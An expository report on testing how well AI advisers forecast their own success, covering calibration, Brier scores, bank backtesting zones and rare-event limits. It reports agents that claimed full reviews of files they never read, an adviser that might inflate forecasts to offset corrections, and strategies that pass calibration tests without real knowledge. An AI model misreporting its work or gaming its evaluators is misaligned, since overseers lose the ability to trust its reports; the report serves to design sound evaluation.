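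Forecasts improve when a separate method turns past attempts into a probability. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports such forecasts, made before each attempt, on three sets of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 and calibration error from 0.03 to 0.10. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 and calibration error from 0.07 to 0.15. The best of these results are good enough for the scheme to work well, but a company can't tell in advance whether forecasts on its own tasks will be as good.

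How well a model judges its own success also depends on when it is asked, and the effect of timing varies with the kind of work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models, the largest of them Kimi K2.6, state their confidence at every step of long web research and other difficult questions. AUROC averaged 0.85 at the end but was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, largely because the agents kept abandoning one line of search for another. Seeing the finished work probably helped here, and not in the software tests, because a researcher who has found the right page can often see that it fits the question, while a wrong change to a program may look just like a right one. An adviser making a forecast in advance has no finished work to examine in either case.

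Models are much better at judging whether their answers to ordinary test questions are right. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, and its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.10. Always stating 76% would have scored 0.18.

No one seems to have published measurements yet of how well the models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, forecast their own success. Older figures are a poor guide to them because the error in a forecast changes with the success rate. An agent that always forecasts a 70% chance of success is 35 points too high if it completes 35% of its tasks, and 20 points too low once it completes 90%.

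### A hard task or a bad attempt

Training can improve a weak agent's forecasts, but the kind of forecast that improves matters. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs. With every action, the agent stated its chance of completing the job. The reward used the Brier score to compare each of these probabilities with the final result, whereas RLCR, described earlier, scores confidence in a single answer.

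Four versions of this reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its jobs. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how often it fails. Its average stated chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts take more steps.

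Training also made the agent's first-step forecasts somewhat better at distinguishing jobs that would succeed from jobs that would fail, raising their AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a check on 64 jobs, the untrained agent had given exactly 50% at the first step of every job.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that this figure combines. The first is telling jobs the agent tends to complete from jobs it tends to fail. In the first three steps, AUROC for this ability went from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 after, though only one of the four rewards produced a clear gain. The second is telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same job. AUROC for this was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no reliable improvement. In TextWorld, another text game, training improved the comparison of attempts during the first few steps,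 but not over the whole attempt.

A claim of bad luck usually implies that the job was risky and that the adviser did it well. An agent like Hathidara's can support the first part. If it gave a difficult order a 40% chance of success and an easy one 90%, and its past orders succeeded at about the rates it forecast, then the difficult order was risky. But the forecast doesn't show whether the adviser did the job well. Suppose the adviser gives two similar orders a 70% chance of arriving on time, then fills in the customs form correctly for one and leaves out a page for the other. If the second order is late, the adviser can truthfully say that three in ten such orders are late, without mentioning the missing page.

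Such differences between attempts can be large. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran nine recent models four times on each of 69 long programming tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. It therefore failed in 63% of its attempts at the tasks it could solve. The corresponding rate for Claude Fable 5.1 was 28%. The task was the same each time, so most of this variation probably came from the agent's own choices.

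An AI adviser that fails at a task it might have completed on another run could call the failure bad luck, but to the company relying on it, the work is unreliable. A calibrated forecast of success includes this unreliability along with outside risks such as storms and strikes, so the company also needs a separate forecast of the adviser's own errors. Where a trial is easy to repeat, running the adviser several times on the same task shows how much of the risk comes from the adviser.

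### AI does better with outside events

AI systems forecast elections, company results and other outside events far better than most agents forecast their own success. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four individual places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) came to a similar conclusion using a different set of questions.

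The ten bots' results don't show that AI advisers in general can now forecast like professionals. Those bots were selected because they had done well, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Developers also build these bots for forecasting, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a coding model for a number. Effort and selection may therefore explain some of the gap between the two kinds of result.

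Still, the comparison is encouraging for the purchasing adviser. Whether brackets arrive on time depends mostly on the supplier, the carrier and the weather, and only partly on the adviser's paperwork, so its forecasts may be closer to a tournament bot's than to a coding agent's. An adviser that recommends changes to a program and then writes them is in a worse position.

### A qualifying trial

Because results vary this much, a company should test its own adviser before relying on its forecasts. In the simplest trial, staff choose suppliers as usual while the adviser records a probability for each order, and nobody acts on it. Testing on past orders is quicker, provided the adviser can see only what the company knew on the day of each order.

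The trial should use the same kind of event as the real work, because an adviser that is overconfident about its success isn't necessarily optimistic about everything. For example, *your agents are not time aware* tested coding agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found that they consistently overestimate how long their work will take.

The adviser must not judge the results of its own trial. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), 68% of runs ended without the coding agent having read all the files it had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The stock controller and the warehouse log are therefore as necessary for checking results during the trial as they are later.

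Some of the cases should be impossible, such as an order for a part that the supplier no longer makes. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave 64 computer tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.5 that could not properly complete them. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks but stopped and correctly explained why in only 26. An adviser may also see that an order can't succeed and recommend it anyway, so the company should check the recommendation as well as the stated probability.

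Suppose the trial covers 300 ordinary orders, of which 225 arrive on time. These are invented results:

| Stated chance | Orders | On time | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 85% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Stating the base rate of 75% for every order would give a Brier score of 0.188, barely worse than the adviser's 0.184. But the adviser's AUROC is 0.68, with an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.74, so it sorts orders better than chance. With 100 orders instead of 300, the interval would be about 0.56 to 0.79. The adviser has useful information but states it too confidently, which the company can correct.

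### Correcting the stated probabilities

In this example, it is enough to halve the odds. A forecast of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which become 9.5 to 1, or 90%. By the same rule, 85% becomes 74% and 75% becomes 60%, almost exactly the shares in the table. The Brier score improves to about 0.173. *Platt scaling*, a standard method, fits a slightly more flexible rule of this kind:

> log odds of the corrected forecast = a × log odds of the stated forecast + b

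Setting a = 1 and b = −0.69 halves the odds. The company chooses a and b to fit the trial, then checks them on later orders, because a correction nearly always looks good on the data used to fit it.

Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as its slope, a, is positive, so it can't improve discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC of 0.58 would not have changed. Such forecasts become well calibrated but nearly useless, because most of them are close to the overall success rate.

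A correction also has to come from similar work. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a simple statistical model to the word-by-word probabilities that an agent's language model produced during a run. A few hundred runs with known results were enough to fit it. The method needs the finished run, so it can't supply advance forecasts, but the paper also tested corrections on new tasks. On a very hard exam, the calibration error was 0.66 for the agents' stated confidence, 0.03 after a correction fitted to that exam, and 0.50 after one fitted to multiple-choice questions. A correction carried over well between two similar sets of factual questions. Anthropic found a related problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where models trained to predict which questions they could answer were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. A correction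 from bracket orders may therefore fail for software contracts, and a new version of the adviser needs a new trial.

#### Who owns the corrected number

When a company corrects its adviser's forecasts, each order has two probabilities, and after a failure people may argue about which one counts. Suppose the adviser states an 85% chance that an order will arrive on time, the company corrects this to 75%, and the order is late. The company can't say it had no warning, because it planned for one late order in four. But its correction doesn't excuse the adviser's error. If 25 out of 100 such orders are late, that is ten more than the adviser predicted.

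The record should therefore keep both the probability the adviser stated and the corrected one. The adviser is accountable for the stated probability, which is the figure to use when it claims bad luck, and whoever fitted the correction is accountable for the corrected one. If only 60% of the orders given a corrected probability of 75% arrive on time, that person has to explain why, even if the adviser is behaving just as it did in the trial. When a vendor builds the correction into its product, the company sees a single number and can treat it as the adviser's own.

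The company has to set the correction before the adviser makes the forecasts to be corrected, and any revision should apply only to later orders. Otherwise, someone could adjust the correction after a bad month until the failures looked normal. A revision will be necessary if the company keeps training the adviser with a proper scoring rule, because once the adviser has learned to say 75% when its chance of success is 75%, the old correction would still cut that forecast to 60%.

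Nothing depended on the forecasts during the trial, but in real use an adviser that benefits from approval can offset the correction by stating 92% where it used to state 85%. The company should keep comparing the adviser's new forecasts with those from the trial, and should suspect inflation if they rise while the suppliers stay the same.

An adviser may still give good recommendations even if its forecasts, after correction, are no more accurate than the base rate. The company can keep using it and record its past success rate as the forecast for every order. If that rate is 80%, the evaluator can still notice when 35 orders in 100 arrive late instead of the expected 20.

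## Testing a run of failures against the forecasts

One late order is some evidence against a forecast of 80%, but it can't refute it. If the adviser's orders arrive on time only 60% of the time, the chance of a late one is 40% instead of 20%. Each late order therefore doubles the odds that the true rate is 60% and not 80%, and each on-time order multiplies those odds by 0.75. The evaluator needs a series of orders to test an ordinary forecast like this one. A single failure is stronger evidence against a more confident forecast. If the adviser says 99% and the true rate is 80%, one late order multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 20.

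### Twenty orders at 80%

Suppose the adviser gives each of 20 orders an 80% chance of arriving on time, and no order affects another. On average four will be late, but the number varies by chance. If each of n orders has a chance f of being late, the chance that exactly k of them are late is

> n! / (k! (n − k)!) × fᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the *binomial distribution*. Adding its values for 6 through 20 gives a chance of about 20% that six or more of the 20 orders are late, so six late orders are quite compatible with a claim of bad luck. The chance of nine or more is only about 1%.

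The evaluator has to choose how many late orders are too many. The table shows how often each choice would lead the evaluator to accuse an adviser whose 80% forecast is correct, or to miss one whose true rate is 60%.

| Evaluator objects at | Accuses an adviser that is right about 80% | Misses an adviser whose true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 late orders | 19.6% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 8.7% | 25.0% |
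| 8 | 3.2% | 41.6% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 59.6% |

With only 20 orders, no threshold works well. An evaluator who waits for nine late orders before accusing an adviser will almost never make a false accusation, but will miss the worse adviser about 60% of the time, even though it fails twice as often as it forecasts. With 100 orders and a threshold of 30 late ones, both error rates fall to between 1% and 2%. Smaller exaggerations are still hard to catch, and the same threshold has an almost 50% chance of missing an adviser whose true on-time rate is 70%.

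The 1% is the chance of nine or more late orders if the forecasts are right, not the chance that the forecasts are right. The chance that they are right also depends, as it did after a single late order, on the alternative explanation and on the manager's starting confidence. Nine late orders and 11 on-time ones multiply the odds of a 60% on-time rate, rather than 80%, by 2⁹ × 0.75¹¹, or about 22. A manager who was 90% sure of the 80% rate, and otherwise suspected 60%, should now put the chance of the lower rate at about 71%. Six late orders out of 20 would multiply the odds by only 1.14, so they would hardly favor either explanation.

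The table also applies only if the evaluator counts once, after the twentieth order. Someone who checks after every order and objects at the first bad stretch is more likely to raise a false alarm. The running odds avoid this problem. The evaluator starts at 1, doubles the number after each late order and multiplies it by 0.75 after each on-time one. If the on-time rate really is 80%, the number stays the same on average (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1). By a standard theorem, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the evaluator looks. If the true rate is 60%, the number reaches 100 after a little under 50 orders on average.

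Too few late orders can also be a warning. If an adviser gives each of 20 orders an 80% chance of being on time and its forecasts are accurate, there is only a 7% chance that one or none will be late. Such a record therefore suggests that the adviser is setting its forecasts low to leave room for failures.

### When the forecasts differ

A useful adviser won't give every order the same probability of arriving on time, so the expected number of late orders is the sum of each order's chance of being late. If the forecast is 95% for ten orders and 65% for another ten, the sum is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, the same as before.

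The binomial formula no longer applies exactly, but a short program can replace it. The program randomly marks each order as late or on time, using that order's own forecast, and counts the late ones. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces at least as many late orders as the company had. In this example, six or more orders are late in 18% of the runs, and nine or more in 0.5%. Using the average forecast in the binomial formula would have given 20% and 1%, which slightly favors the adviser.

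It also matters which orders were late. Suppose six were late, three from each group. The total is unremarkable, but if the 95% forecasts were right, the chance of three or more late orders among those ten would be only 1.2%. The adviser seems overconfident about the suppliers it rates most reliable.

An evaluator who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that looks bad. If ten separate groups each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. The company should therefore choose the groups before the results come in, or demand stronger evidence from each group when it tests many.

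### Late orders with one cause

All these figures assume that orders are late independently. Suppose instead that the 20 orders travel on four ships, five to a ship, and that each ship has a 20% chance of being late. Every forecast of 80% is still correct, and the expected number of late orders is still four. But two late ships delay ten orders, and the chance of at least two is 18%. An evaluator who objects at nine late orders would now accuse an honest adviser 18% of the time instead of 1%.

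The 20 orders carry only as much information as four independent ones. More generally, if orders come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between two results in the same group, the variance of the total is larger than the binomial formula implies by a factor of

> 1 + (m − 1) × r

For the ships, m is 5 and r is 1, so the factor is 5. If a late ship delayed only some of its cargo and r were 0.25, the factor would be 2, and the 20 orders would count as 10 independent ones.

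The adviser can then claim that nine failures were one piece of bad luck. This may be true, and the evaluator can check it against the port notices and carrier scans that the company named as sources when it recorded the forecasts. The company should also decide beforehand what counts as a group, such as orders on the same ship, because an adviser that is allowed to group failures afterwards can always find something they have in common.

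A shared cause doesn't always clear the adviser. Nine orders could fail because the adviser copied the same wrong address into all of them. Putting every urgent order on the same ship may also be a bad recommendation, even if the 80% forecast for each order is accurate. To record this risk, the company can also ask the adviser to forecast the chance that nine or more of the 20 orders will be late. An adviser that accounts for orders sharing a ship should give about 18%, while one that treats the orders as independent will give 1%.

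### How bank supervisors count bad days

Bank supervisors have dealt with the same problem since the 1990s. Banks that trade in shares, bonds and currencies estimate how much they could lose, and those estimates help determine how much capital they must hold. Low estimates save banks money, so banks have a reason to understate their risk.

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set an international standard for checking these estimates. Each day, the bank states a loss that its actual loss should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a bigger loss is an *exception*. Supervisors count the exceptions over the most recent 250 trading days, and an accurate model should average 2.5. The standard sorts banks into three zones based on this count. The last two columns of the table follow from the Committee's figures, which assume that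 days are independent.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance if losses stay within the limit on 99% of days | Chance if they do so on only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models with 97% coverage and 43.9% of those with 98% coverage. Raising the threshold to seven would reduce the share of accurate models wrongly rejected to 1.4%, but supervisors would then accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage. The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both errors low, so it put a zone of doubt between acceptance and rejection.

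In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the bank's capital requirement, by more for nine exceptions than for five. The increase partly corrects the bank's estimates. Five exceptions in 250 days mean that the estimates covered losses on 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the estimates would have to be about 14% larger to cover 99%. The Committee set the increase for five exceptions at roughly that proportion.

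#### The bank's claim of bad luck

The 1996 text says that the Committee has "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", and that increases in the yellow zone are not purely automatic. But the burden of proof is on the bank to show that its model is fundamentally sound.

To help with this, the bank documents and explains every exception. The Committee lists four kinds of explanation:

- The model has a basic fault, such as a computer that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225.
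- The model is too imprecise about some investments.
- The bank had bad luck, or markets moved in a way the model did not anticipate.
- The bank changed its positions during the day, after the model had made its estimate.

The bad-luck category is broad, covering both pure chance (the 1% of days that even a perfect model leaves uncovered) and days when prices swung more than the model predicted. The Committee includes the second kind because every such model relies on past markets and will sometimes be wrong when markets change. But a model that keeps underestimating the swings is making bad forecasts. Similarly, a purchasing adviser that says "there were more storms than I expected" is admitting a forecasting error, though perhaps a forgivable one.

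In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and automatically raises the requirement. A major shift in the markets, however, can produce many exceptions in a short time for a single reason. In that case alone, the supervisor may instead require only that the bank update its model quickly, but the Committee reserves this for the most extraordinary circumstances.

#### What the current rules changed

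The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, effective from 2023, keeps the 250 days, the 99% level and the boundaries between the zones, though the yellow zone is now called amber. It no longer mentions bad luck or the burden of proof. In the amber zone, the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement, whereas the older text allowed the bank to argue against an increase. Under the committee's accompanying *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, supervisors should still encourage the bank to present more information before they act.

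Banks must still explain each exception, but they can have one disregarded only on narrow grounds. A bank may ask to disregard an exception caused by a risk its model can't capture if it has evidence of that cause and the separate capital requirement for that risk was larger than the loss. Relief for market-wide shifts now depends on accurate models failing across different banks, so one bank's account of an extraordinary market is not enough. If a bank can't produce a day's result or risk estimate, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by losing the data.

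All of this applies fairly directly to AI advisers. An order without a forecast should count as a failure. If an adviser attributes a late order to a port closure, its forecast should have given closures a realistic probability. If a storm really was exceptional, it should also have delayed other companies' orders through the same port and orders that other advisers recommended.

Whoever supplies or runs the adviser should bear the burden of proof, since they can inspect its files and the company it advises often can't. They should produce documents that the adviser did not write, because its own account is poor evidence. Banks can lose permission to use a model, and a company can similarly require human approval for an adviser's orders until the adviser's record improves.

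The zones themselves need recalculating. The Committee starts the yellow zone where an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of having that many exceptions or fewer, and the red zone where the chance is at least 99.99%. Applied to orders with a forecast of 80%, its method gives the following results:

| Orders | Late orders | Zone | Chance if 80% is right | Chance if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
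| 20 | 0–6 | Green | 91.3% | 25.0% |
| 20 | 7–11 | Yellow | 8.7% | 69.3% |
| 20 | 12 or more | Red | 0.01% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0–26 | Green | 94.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 27–35 | Yellow | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| 100 | 36 or more | Red | 0.01% | 82.1% |

After 20 orders, the number of failures alone will rarely be enough to find the worse adviser at fault, but it will usually put that adviser in the yellow zone, where someone has to justify the failures. After 100 orders, the number of failures provides most of the evidence. Banks get 250 results a year from each model, so a company that places 20 orders a year will have to rely much more on documents than banks do.

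### What a calibrated record can hide

Counting failures tests only calibration, so an adviser that gives every order the company's average success rate will pass.

The Brier score captures both calibration and discrimination. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) explain a long-established way to write it as the sum of two parts. The evaluator groups the orders by forecast. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its actual success rate. The *refinement score* measures how mixed the results are within each group. A group with success rate *a* contributes *a*(1 − *a*), which is zero if all its orders succeed or all fail, and largest if half succeed.

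The three invented advisers from the start of this report, each with 14 of 20 orders on time, have these scores:

| Adviser | Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every order | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B | 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| C | 99% or 80% | 0.049 | 0.170 | 0.219 |

C has the worst Brier score, but only because it attaches the wrong numbers to its groups. The company can fix this by replacing each forecast with the success rate on earlier occasions when the adviser gave the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this removes the calibration part of the score, even if suppliers change their behavior unpredictably. No relabeling can help A, because it has only one group. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

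*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* makes the same point about AI agents, proving that the usual calibration error can be zero both for an agent's true chances of success and for a blurred version that replaces them with group averages. AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the forecasts. In one experiment, Gemma 4 31B stated its confidence throughout 201 customer-service tasks, mostly at 90%, 95% or 100%. Correcting these figures with Platt scaling changed the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the margin of error, but improved the log score by 5.67. The forecasts scored far worse than a constant forecast of the average success rate before the correction, and only 0.008 better than it afterwards.

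Two well-calibrated advisers may rank differently under different scores. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who becomes calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper score, but a forecaster who is more refined than another under the Brier score may not be more refined under a different one. For example, suppose adviser D gives 15 orders an 80% chance and five orders a 40% chance, and is right about both rates. D's Brier score is 0.180, slightly worse than B's 0.170. But a company that gains only from orders with a chance above 45% would place every order B describes, so B's forecasts never change what it does. D's forecasts would lead it to reject the five orders with a 40% chance. The company should choose a score that fits its decisions, and do so before it sees how the advisers rank.

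### Passing the test without knowing anything

An adviser that always states the average success rate needs to know that rate, and its forecasts will become miscalibrated if the rate shifts. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated on any sequence of results, even if the success rate shifts, provided it may choose some of its forecasts at random.

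Randomness is essential because an opponent who could predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time. The opponent can't do this if they have to choose the weather before the forecaster randomly picks the forecast.

The proof is easiest to follow as a game, and *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) sets out one version. Each day a "rainmaker" decides whether it will rain, and a forecaster announces a probability of rain. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's method, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls, the forecaster could easily be calibrated by announcing the true probability each day, rounded to the nearest 10%. In the long run, the frequencies of rain would match the forecasts. So the forecaster has a good reply to every method the rainmaker could use.

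By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where both sides can randomize, a forecaster that has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's methods also has a single strategy that does well against all of them. It can use that strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N, so the average gap is guaranteed to be at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and at most 5 after 8,000. According to Hart, many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper at once because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

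#### A strategy an ignorant adviser could use

The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists but not what it is. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple one for a coarse test with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The adviser passes if at least half of its 75% orders arrive on time and at most half of its 25% orders do. It keeps two running totals:

- the *shortfall*, which is how many more on-time orders the 75% group would need to reach half;
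- the *excess*, which is how many on-time orders the 25% group has beyond half.

If the shortfall is zero or less, the adviser forecasts 75%. If the excess is zero or less, it forecasts 25%. If both are positive, it chooses between the two forecasts at random, favoring 25% when the shortfall is larger and 75% when the excess is larger. With a shortfall of 3 and an excess of 1, it forecasts 25% with probability 3/4 and 75% with probability 1/4.

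Suppose the next order is on time. With probability 3/4, the excess grows by half an order, and with probability 1/4, the shortfall shrinks by half an order. The shortfall shrinks only a third as often as the excess grows, but it is three times as large, so their effects on the expected square cancel. These effects are 3/4 × 2 × 1 × ½ and −1/4 × 2 × 3 × ½, leaving only the constant ¼ from squaring the half-order change. If the order is late, the signs reverse and the effects cancel again.

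The sum of the two squares therefore grows by no more than ¼ per order on average, whatever the suppliers do. After 10,000 orders, the sum averages at most 2,500. Neither total will typically be much above 50, or 0.5% of the orders, so the adviser passes using only its own past results.

#### Harder tests have the same weakness

An evaluator might also demand calibration on selected orders, such as those that follow two late ones. But Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, report that an ignorant forecaster can satisfy any list of such rules at once, even an endless one. They also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers far more than calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is almost sure to pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same probability. This is easiest to see when there is only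 one forecast. Any probability might be the true one, so a test that must not fail an honest expert has to pass practically everyone. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, extend this to tests with no fixed end. An ignorant expert can avoid rejection for any number of periods it chooses in advance. They also show that an evaluator can sometimes prevent this by ruling out certain theories from the start, but may then reject an expert whose theory is true.

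These theorems show that a designer should not reward calibration alone, because a model has no reason to learn anything about suppliers if it can get the same reward without doing so. They don't mean that real advisers are gaming their evaluators. The general strategies can be very hard to compute, and an adviser with a steady success rate can pass a calibration test more easily by stating that rate.

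### Comparing advisers with each other and with a benchmark

The impossibility results concern a forecaster tested alone. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose testing several together on the occasions when they disagree. If one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise when another gives 30%, the frequency of rises on those occasions can't match both forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities will pass this *cross-calibration* test whatever the others do, and that an ignorant expert tested alongside a true one will fail in all but a small set of possible worlds. "Small" here has a technical meaning that doesn't translate into a percentage.

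Suppose one purchasing adviser gives each of 50 orders an 80% chance of arriving on time, another gives each 60%, and 31 arrive on time. The first adviser's forecasts implied ten late orders and the second's implied 20. In fact, 19 were late. If the first adviser's probabilities were right, the chance of 19 or more late orders was about one in 400. It can hardly blame the extra late orders on unforeseeable luck when a competitor with the same information forecast them.

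Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a simpler comparison. As Feinberg and Stewart describe it, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what happened and picks the expert with the larger product, which is the same as comparing their total log scores. If one of the two experts is informed, the test can identify that expert to any desired precision within a fixed time.

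Comparing an adviser with a rival can expose a weakness that the adviser's own record doesn't show. Suppose half of all orders have a 90% chance of arriving on time and the other half have a 10% chance, mixed at random. An adviser that can't tell the two kinds apart can say 50% every time, and nobody can fault it from its record alone. A rival that can tell them apart says 90% or 10%. If the outcome the rival called more likely happens for 18 of 20 orders, the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes is about 1,600 times the adviser's.

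Both methods depend on having a suitable rival. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test always picks one expert, even if neither knows anything. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test usually prevents two ignorant experts from both passing, but only if they can't coordinate their random choices. It also sometimes fails a true expert. Two advisers that run on the same model might in effect coordinate by giving the same answers.

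#### Beating the company's own records

A company with only one adviser can compare it with a *benchmark*, a simple forecast that needs no expertise. For a purchasing company, this could be each supplier's past share of on-time deliveries, calculated from what the company knew on the day of the order. The evaluator applies the same proper score to both, and often reports the percentage by which the adviser improves on the benchmark's Brier score. In the earlier invented qualifying trial, the adviser improved on the base rate by only 2%, or by 8% after the company corrected the adviser's overconfidence.

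The evaluator should require a forecaster to beat the benchmark by a clear margin, because Pomatto shows that an ignorant forecaster can almost always beat it by a tiny amount. Suppose the benchmark gives every order a 50% chance. Over 20 orders, it treats about a million possible sequences of results as equally likely. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the rest. It has then given the actual sequence a slightly higher probability than the benchmark did, unless the actual sequence is the one it ruled out, which has about a one in a million chance of happening.

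Such a trick can't reliably produce a large margin. If the benchmark's probabilities are correct, no forecaster has more than a 5% chance of its product of probabilities ever reaching 20 times the benchmark's. A forecaster with real knowledge can reach that margin fairly quickly. Adviser B, with its forecasts of 90% and 50%, would need just over 30 orders on average to reach it against a benchmark of 70%.

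Adviser A would never pass this test, because its forecasts are the same as the benchmark's. If every order really has a 70% chance, A is stating the exact truth and fails anyway. The impossibility theorems therefore don't apply to this test, since they cover only tests that a truthful forecaster can expect to pass. The company loses little by failing A, because it could have got the same forecast from its own records.

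## Why rare events defeat the check

Disasters, unlike late deliveries, happen too rarely for a company to check the adviser's forecasts by counting them, yet they are the failures it would most like explained. Suppose the adviser gives each supplier it recommends a 0.1% chance of sending faulty brackets that force the manufacturer to recall its products, when the true chance is 1%. The record may not show this tenfold error for a long time.

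| Recommendations | Chance of no recall if 0.1% is right | Chance of no recall if 1% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 82% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Almost zero |

If an adviser puts the risk of a recall at 0.1% per recommendation and the true risk might instead be 1%, 100 recommendations without a recall multiply the odds in the adviser's favor by only about 2.5. One recall among the 100 would multiply the odds in favor of the 1% figure by about four. A manager who began with 90% confidence in the adviser would still think it was probably right and would accept its claim of bad luck.

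A company needs about 3,000 recommendations without a recall to show with 95% confidence that the recall rate is below 0.1%. To show that the rate is below a threshold ten times lower, it needs ten times as many. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have taken decades or centuries to drive that far.

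### How little the scores change

If an adviser states 0.1% for an event whose true probability is 1%, its expected Brier penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per recommendation. That is less than the 0.0001 increase from stating 79% for a delivery whose true probability is 80%.

This difference is small compared with the variation due to chance. The overconfident adviser scores 0.0179 worse than one that correctly states 1% when there is a recall, and 0.0001 better when there isn't. The standard deviation of this gap is about 0.0018, or 22 times its average. For the average gap to be two standard errors from zero, the company needs (2 × 22)² cases, or about 2,000, which would include about 20 recalls.

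Counting recalls works sooner. An evaluator who objects after three or more recalls in 500 recommendations would catch the overconfident adviser 88% of the time and wrongly accuse an accurate one 1.4% of the time. But the company would typically have suffered five recalls by then, and smaller errors take much longer to find. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cases. When the true probability was 0.1%, the Brier score failed to separate them 79% of the time.

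A score that mixes rare events with ordinary ones hides skill at forecasting disasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the others has a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the others gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1.

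The Brier score also penalizes a forecast of 0% very lightly when the true chance is small. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than a forecast of 25%, as *The problem with the Brier score* points out. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained without guardrails sometimes gave a probability of 0 to events that were unlikely but quite possible.

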